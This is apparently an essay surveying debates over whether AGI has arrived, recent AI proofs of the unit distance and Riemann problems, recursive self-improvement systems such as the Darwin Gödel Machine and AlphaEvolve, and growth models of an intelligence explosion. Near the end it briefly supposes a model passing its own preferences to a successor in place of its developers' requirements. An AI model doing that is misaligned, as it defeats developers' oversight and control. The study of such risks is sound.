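Nine months before Alpöge's proof, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same claim earlier, comparing language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. The *Nature* essay drew more replies, partly because it stated its standard for AGI openly and tried to answer the usual objections.

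### The argument in *Nature*

The argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence consists of breadth and sufficient depth. Breadth means ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in them rather than superficially.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or can do everything, yet people are the standard example of general intelligence.
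3. People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way.
4. By that standard, current models have enough breadth and depth.

It follows that if individual people are generally intelligent, so are current models. Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence for the fourth premise. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The next tier is expert work, such as gold-medal scores at mathematical olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and his co-authors don't require because very few people achieve it.

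Several philosophers replied on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay starts from a common definition of general intelligence that already refers to humans, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Yet when critics mention tasks that need a body, the essay calls this bias towards humans. Chen and his co-authors could answer that moving one's hands isn't a cognitive task, but LeCun, for one, thinks that predicting how objects will move is central to intelligence.

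Tim Maudlin objected to the third premise, using a giant lookup table much like Block's to argue that good answers are evidence of intelligence but don't prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on what else one knows. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if one knows that someone has been stocking the shelves with lifelike imitations. Similarly, a good answer is weaker evidence of a person's intelligence if they might be reading it off a phone. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. Maudlin also said that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

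Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, that people and models aren't comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. On this view, intelligence isn't needed to explain what the models do. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Token prediction also describes what developers trained a model to do, not how the model does it. Researchers had to look inside the Manhattan taxi model to find that it predicted turns by keeping track of its position on a map.

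### Parrots, bodies and oracles

The essay answers ten objections, including the charge that models are stochastic parrots. It replies that they can solve new, unpublished mathematical problems, according to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Critics often make this charge by saying that models only interpolate, or fill in between known examples rather than going beyond them. One commenter in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) agreed, but added that people also interpolate most of the time, even in science. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply because a model's inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost any new one lies outside the range of its training examples.

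The essay's answer on world models is the one that Ali Hasan criticised for ignoring Searle, namely that the ability to predict is enough.

Chen and his co-authors argue that intelligence doesn't need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. On Daily Nous, Will Conner called the comparison with Hawking illegitimate because Hawking was an embodied person who acted on his own initiative. Conner thinks the serious version of the objection is that general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. Hawking got plenty of feedback. Coding agents also get plenty by running their programs and reading the error messages, though only in a very limited world.

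The essay concedes that models don't set their own goals or start work unprompted. It compares them with the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even though it waited to be asked. Conner objects that a plausible account of general intelligence would require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and that the essay, in using the oracle example, simply assumes this account is wrong. The disagreement matters in practice because an oracle could greatly help a research laboratory without being able to run one.

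Children learn from far fewer examples than models do. The essay replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. This reply works if intelligence means what a system can do. On Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, so the reply rejects his definition without showing that it is wrong.

### Hinton on understanding

Chen and his co-authors argue mainly from what models can do. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, concludes from how models work that they understand what they say. In lectures in 2024 and 2025, he compared words to Lego bricks with many dimensions and slightly flexible shapes. Each word starts with a rough shape, which represents a list of features, and the network adjusts the shapes until the words in a sentence fit together. Hinton thinks this fitting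 together is understanding, and that people understand language in much the same way. His example is "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Nobody has seen the verb before, but the other words leave little doubt about its meaning.

He traces the idea to a tiny network he built in 1985, which learned facts about two families, such as who was whose aunt. Nobody told the network about generations or family branches, but it developed features for both and used them to answer questions that were not in its training data. He considers large language models descendants of that network. Older autocomplete programs counted which words tended to follow which, whereas a language model stores no sentences and generates each one from features.

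Hinton also thinks that a model's confident falsehoods, usually called "hallucinations", should be called "confabulations", a phenomenon psychologists have long studied in people. He cites John Dean, who testified about meetings in Richard Nixon's White House. Tapes later showed that Dean had many details wrong but the gist right, because he was reconstructing the meetings rather than replaying them. On Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objected that models make mistakes completely different in kind from people's.

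Hinton's account fits the Othello and taxi experiments, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks predicting words rules out understanding them. It won't persuade Searle's followers, who would say that fitting features together is still symbol handling. Hinton's forecasts have been less reliable. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, notes that ten years later there is a dire shortage of radiologists. A network that reads scans well still can't do the rest of a radiologist's job.

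### The unit distance conjecture

New mathematics is some of the best evidence against the charge that models only parrot their training data, because a model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist. Before May 2026, sceptics could play this evidence down. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AI proofs of Erdős's problems mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. On 16 April the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, published a list of ten well-known ones. A month later, an OpenAI model had solved one of them.

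The problem, from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into one unit, which gives about 8 pairs for each point. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs per point, but this number grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

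The model found arrangements that break this limit. It replaced the grid with points from a series of ever more complicated number systems, which behave like grids in more and more dimensions, and flattened them onto the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version. If f measures the number of dimensions, an arrangement has at most A^f points and at least ½ · B^f pairs one unit apart. A and B stay fixed as f grows, and B is slightly larger than A. The number of pairs is therefore at least

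½ · n^(log B / log A),

and the exponent is greater than 1. In their version it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen used the internal model, and colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. The model had produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with help from another AI tool. Nine outside mathematicians shortened and generalised the argument. One of them, Will Sawin, saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

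The nine differ on how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, measures a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need. If k bits of hints let an expert finish the proof in time t, its difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since without the hints the expert could try all 2^k possibilities. For this proof, the first hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Gowers suspects that the full list is fairly short. He was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought proving it would have taken a major new idea.

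Hints look easier in hindsight, though. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample of this general kind and failed. He had kept the complexity of the number systems bounded, because letting it grow is "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often models produce incorrect proofs.

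### The Riemann hypothesis

The second case involved much more human guidance and a far harder problem. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but said it didn't expect those techniques to prove the whole hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November.

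Alpöge had meant to work on the problem since his student days. He says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. The argument resembles one mathematicians had used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis. Claude then took the argument into a field in which Alpöge says he has little expertise, and proposed the step that astonished him most.

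They released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files passed his checks the next day, including a check with a second, independently written program. People don't yet fully understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for readers reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that the guide itself doesn't yet prove.

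Both results refute the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. In the unit distance case, the model worked alone but used ideas that were mostly in the literature. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude contributed surprising steps to a much deeper proof, but an expert had chosen the direction.

In both cases people chose the problem. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, points out that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through long lists of problems. The proofs also don't show that a model can learn a job over months. They are even weaker evidence of reliability, because a mathematician can throw away a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that passes the check, but someone who asks an agent to pay a bill needs the payment to be right the first time.

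### Uneven ability

The most serious objection to the *Nature* argument is that systems that can prove theorems still fail at things most people find easy. Mitchell calls this "jagged intelligence". In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Those models are now old, and critics who rely on such examples may be describing faults that developers have since fixed.

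Newer systems have their own odd gaps. Even GPT-6.2 Astra falls well short of full marks on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. In February, a commenter at Leiter Reports wrote that the leading models, when asked to draw a possum and label its body parts, produced good drawings but more or less random labels, with "ear" pointing to a foot.

The gaps appear even within mathematics. In August Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to settle a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid considers the nearly 100-page paper very poorly written, Quanta Magazine reports. When Claude wrote out the Riemann proof in prose, it filled more than 250,000 pages, and the first theorem began by noting that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

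In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that such failures don't disprove general intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by how well a system achieves goals across environments, but they think there is no neutral way to weight those goals and environments, so nobody can place all minds on one scale. People also fall for optical illusions and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, which might look ridiculous by the standards of a machine without those weaknesses. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has broad abilities.

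This supports the claim that current models are *generally* intelligent, but it weakens the claim that their intelligence is *human-level*, since that phrase assumes a scale. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the *Nature* essay, arguing that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

Unevenness is also a problem for the third premise, that people should judge machines as they judge each other. Chen and his co-authors say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already supplied. But in people, as Mitchell notes, one skill is often a good guide to similar ones. We can therefore infer a lot about a person from a little evidence. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematical olympiad can almost certainly label a drawing of a possum, but a model has to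 be tested on the drawing separately.

A model that can't tell when it is likely to be wrong will have trouble with almost any job, whereas mislabelling a possum may not affect anything else it does. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors describe a 2025 experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. Later models may do better. If they don't, the fault would count against their generality, and not just their likeness to people, because it would affect their work in every field without an equivalent of Lean to catch mistakes.

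## What it means for AI to improve itself

People who dispute whether AI could improve itself explosively also disagree about definitions. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, while OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of it in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Models were writing a similar share of the code at both companies, so the companies disagreed mostly about what the term means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That definition would cover almost every technology since the dawn of humanity, including hammers, which blacksmiths use to make better hammers.

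Getting better through practice isn't enough either. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that it did so using a fixed learning method that people had designed. It got better at the games but no better at designing learning methods.

That leaves four things that people call self-improvement:

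- A program rewrites its own code. Researchers have done this in experiments.
- AI improves parts of the process that produces it, such as training software or chips. Companies already use the results.
- AI does a growing share of a laboratory's research while people direct it. This is happening now.
- AI designs and trains its successor with no human researcher. Nobody has achieved this.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

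The strictest version is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile:

1. The machine starts with a program for its task, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal. The goal is usually to get as much reward as possible over the rest of its lifetime, after subtracting the cost of computing.
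2. While the machine works on its task, the proof searcher looks for a piece of code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof about that code.
3. The proof must establish that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is.
4. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. It can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

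Step 3 is stricter than it looks, because a machine that keeps its current code can continue searching for a better rewrite. A rewrite that sped up the task slightly but deleted the proof searcher would normally fail the test, because it would prevent all later improvements. Schmidhuber therefore describes any rewrite that passes the test as globally optimal, relative to what the machine can prove.

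Gödel's theorem, which Lucas and Penrose used to argue against machine minds, also limits this machine. It has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either. But people adopt useful changes without proof all the time, and proofs about real software are very hard to find. For example, nobody can prove that a coding agent will do better with an extra testing tool, because the tool might confuse it.

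Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with one simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and only the harness could change. Each round went as follows:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
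2. The parent read the logs of its own test and proposed a new feature.
3. It added the feature to a copy of its own code, which became a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it went on to 50 more, and the most promising agents attempted 200 in all.
5. Every agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

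After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original editing tool could only handle whole files, and the agents improved it to show selected lines and replace short passages. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

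OpenAI later abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. But the agent that evolved on it also scored 28.9% on another benchmark, Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so it had not merely adapted to the quirks of one test.

In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents made none. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the full system's process was recursive, with better agents also being better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues assume that this is generally so, since changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent with a higher benchmark score does not always have more potential for further self-improvement.

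Later experiments haven't settled the matter. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes AIDE², a system from the startup Weco that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of an agent. The later versions also did better on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody showed that they were better at producing the next version. Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that some systems have improved how they make later changes, but only in limited settings. None has shown self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

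### Why a fixed model sets a limit

A better harness can get more out of the model, but it can't change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues put the best harness from their SWE-bench run around two other models, again without changing the weights:

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same harness added 10 points to one score and 40 to the other, so its value depended heavily on the model inside it. The model also limits the search because it proposes the changes. If it cannot produce a particular improvement, more rounds may not help. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training code and thereby change the model.

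They also used fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This removes one restriction, but a new search procedure doesn't by itself produce a stronger model.

A fixed test can limit further progress even if the model improves. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, reports that self-editing agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything the test can measure. For example, an agent that solves every task on a benchmark gets no information about which further changes would help. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators have proposed a method for overcoming this limit.

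### AI that improves its own production

A system can contribute to a better model without changing its own code. The best documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced as an agent for designing algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first writes instructions, a working program to start from and an evaluator that scores programs. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, the evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best go into a database that the system draws on for the next round of proposals.

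One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a small piece of heavily used code) that multiplies large matrices when Google trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the multiplication, which sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup shortens a job by about 19%, so for the total saving to be 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

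AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so there is a loop in which Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But a 1% cut in training time doesn't make a model much better at finding the next saving. Google also uses a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve that recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agent was a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In each case, people chose the target and decided whether to use the result.

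### Research under human direction

AI can also take on whole research projects. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on a question in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic scored the work by how much of a gap it closed:

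share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of work in total. That is far more hours than two people work in a week. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

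OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check how much such systems contribute. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

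### Building a successor

To build its successor, an AI would have to choose the new model's design and training data, write the code, run the training, notice when something went wrong and judge whether the result was better. People might still supply the electricity and the chips. Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026) reports that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself in July 2026. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sees an over 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

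Automating more of a laboratory's research wouldn't necessarily produce AI that improves itself. AI could write 99% of the laboratory's code while people still made every decision about what the code was for. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Schlak that two abilities were missing. Models couldn't break a very broad goal, such as developing a superintelligence, into the right smaller ones, and they weren't good enough at judging their own results.

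Salvaggio describes an experiment that supports Yang. Researchers gave agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents coped with the engineering but made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

Anthropic argues that transformative ideas in AI come years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. It also suggests that research judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* predicts instead that improvements requiring new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future.

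The year's mathematical results are evidence that models can produce surprising ideas. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a training method that works on small models may fail on large ones, as the agents' method in the safety project partly did. Finding out can require an expensive training run, so judging which ideas to test matters more in AI research than in mathematics. Even if models acquire that judgement, a laboratory or government could decide to keep people in charge.

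### What the "self" is

Of the systems described here, only the Gödel machine is a single program that keeps getting better, as the term "self-improvement" suggests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent modifies a copy of itself and remains unchanged in the archive. AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of later models, and a successor would be a new network with its own weights. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) likewise describes an AI system that creates "another, better AI system".

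Some researchers define self-improvement more narrowly. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) uses the term only when the same agent makes the improvements and receives them. AIDE² does not meet this definition, because one agent rewrote another's code. The distinction is useful in the laboratory, since an agent that improves itself may make its next improvement more easily. It matters less to whether AI could improve explosively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the loop can include agents, people, automatic tests and computing infrastructure, as long as each round increases the capacity for further improvement.

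Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, and doubts that a closed loop of AI agents would keep improving. Today's agents are usually copies of one model, so he expects them to converge on the same ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until there is only noise. He thinks a working loop needs variety and a signal good enough to replace human judgement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine supports Salvaggio's point about variety. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier agents, so that each new agent could build only on the latest version, a bad change held back every later version and the results were worse. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents. But the experiment also shows that software can supply some of the variety, even with a single underlying model. Automatic tests scored each version, so Salvaggio's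 doubt is strongest for research without such tests.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next leap in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents rather than from a single mind, with intelligence "growing like a city". They think earlier leaps came from new forms of cooperation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy that the accounts helped to run. They add that reasoning models already produce something like a debate between points of view as they work through a problem, and that strengthening this debate makes the models' answers more accurate.

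That last finding can support either side, because if one model can hold the debate by itself, a single system might have many of the advantages of a society. The historical argument also concerns the form of an explosion, not its speed. Human institutions took centuries to develop, but software agents can copy themselves and divide up a task immediately, so a society of agents could speed up research as much as a single mind could. Evans and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion is in a sense "already here", which makes sense only if the term doesn't require years of progress to happen within months.

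The "self" in "self-improvement" may matter more for safety. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that sees its successor as another self would have a reason to pass on its own preferences instead of following its developers' requirements.

### Four terms to keep apart

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the argument over the word by defining four narrower terms. The last column applies them to AI in late 2026.

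| Term | Meaning | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to it tomorrow | Yes, and for a long time |
| Automatable research | AI can make technical improvements by itself, at least equal to those of human researchers and at the same cost | Not for AI research as a whole |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute | Probably not, by their rough estimate |
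| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time | No |

The definition of an explosion as growth to infinity is a mathematical idealisation, since nothing physical becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of progress within months. Their definition is easier to apply, and AI could meet it without meeting the stricter one.

None of the four terms guarantees the next. AlphaEvolve is part of a feedback loop but depends on people. Even if AI could do all AI research, progress might slow down. Suppose AI doubles algorithmic efficiency in a year, and the next doubling takes twice as much work. That doubling will take 16 months if the improved AI works one and a half times as fast, but eight months if it works three times as fast. Good's argument for an explosion therefore needs another premise about how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

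Acceleration doesn't require full automation either, because a fixed number of researchers could make ever faster progress if their AI tools improved quickly enough. Acceleration can also continue without an explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. If capabilities grew by 10% in one year, 20% in the next, 30% in the year after that, and so on, their growth would speed up indefinitely, but they would still be finite at every date.

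## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its mathematics

### Good's missing premise

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences of a long paper. jefftk (2026), who had never seen anyone cite the rest, read it for *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good's first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His best-known line says that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

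With its steps written out, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.
2. So it can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself, since people designed it.
3. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on.
4. So machine intelligence will explode.

The argument has a gap between its last two steps, because endless improvement needn't add up to much. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the next 2.5% better, and so on. No machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Even if every improvement were as large as the last, each might take longer to find. Good's argument needs a further premise, that each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.

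A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, considers a machine that improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time T would grow like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. A machine with an intelligence score of a million would improve only twice as fast as one with a score of a thousand. Chess programs show diminishing returns of this kind as they get more computing power. According to the post, it is very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns too, though nobody knows.

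David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in 2010. His version has three premises, each on condition that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop:

1. People will build AI that matches human intelligence.
2. If they do, AI that surpasses the most intelligent human will follow.
3. If that follows, so will AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

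The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". If so, the improvements don't shrink from one generation to the next. At a steady 10% per generation, the fiftieth machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers expects faster growth, with a 10% increase in one generation leading to an increase of well over 10% in the next. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but that was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important.

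Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in Chalmers's use of Turing as an example. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, so his case can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers notes that he could restate the whole argument in terms of design ability. But then he would have to say how good Turing's machines were at designing machines, and it isn't obvious that they could design any.

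### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet objected to an earlier part of the argument, in which Good treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but they can solve problems that nobody could solve then because they have writing, schools and instruments. A more intelligent machine in unchanged surroundings might therefore gain little. Chollet added that no single human brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself, and that doing so takes a whole civilisation.

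Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, replied to Chollet within weeks that some minds do well in a very wide range of surroundings. Human brains evolved on Earth but also work on the Moon. An AI's surroundings can also change along with it. A laboratory that improves its model can run more copies, give them better tools and let them read one another's results. Chollet's point is therefore a stronger objection to a lone machine that thinks its way to superintelligence than to a large automated laboratory.

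He also responded to this by arguing that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better instruments and software. Yet he judged that physics had advanced no faster in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, although far more people were working on it. His objection that discoveries get harder to make doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence.

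### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of drugs approved by the US regulator per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

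Thorstad thinks AI researchers would also run out of easy discoveries, even if they were better than human researchers, because the supply depends on the problem and not on who is working on it. He accepts that they would have one advantage, since humans have to spend ever longer learning what others have already found. A small decline in returns in each round of research becomes a large one over many rounds.

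He also thinks people underestimate how much growth the hypothesis requires. In one model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A curve like this can fit past data well and still be a poor guide to the future. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population, and it implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth stayed close to the curve for the next few years but then slowed, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off.

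Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an explosion should provide strong evidence for it. That is reasonable, but diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, because if AI does the research, the supply of researchers also grows as AI improves. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and a model from economics can be used to estimate both.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it relates algorithmic efficiency, A, to research labour, L. The speed at which efficiency improves is

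dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up as more researchers work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.68 if λ = 0.75, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

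Now suppose that AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues describe two ways in which L could then grow with A. If A measures how cheaply a model runs, a laboratory that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If A measures how cheaply a laboratory can train a model, doubling A gives it more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth a proportional increase in numbers, which they admit is questionable. In both cases L = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

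growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. Each time the total research done so far doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Take a first doubling of six months, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.5. The next doubling takes 0.84 times as long, or about five months, and the one after that a little over four. The times form a geometric series whose sum is finite:

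6 / (1 − 0.841) ≈ 38 months.

Taken literally, this calculation implies infinite efficiency after 38 months. Something would stop the process before then, but efficiency would already be 1,000 times higher after 31 months.

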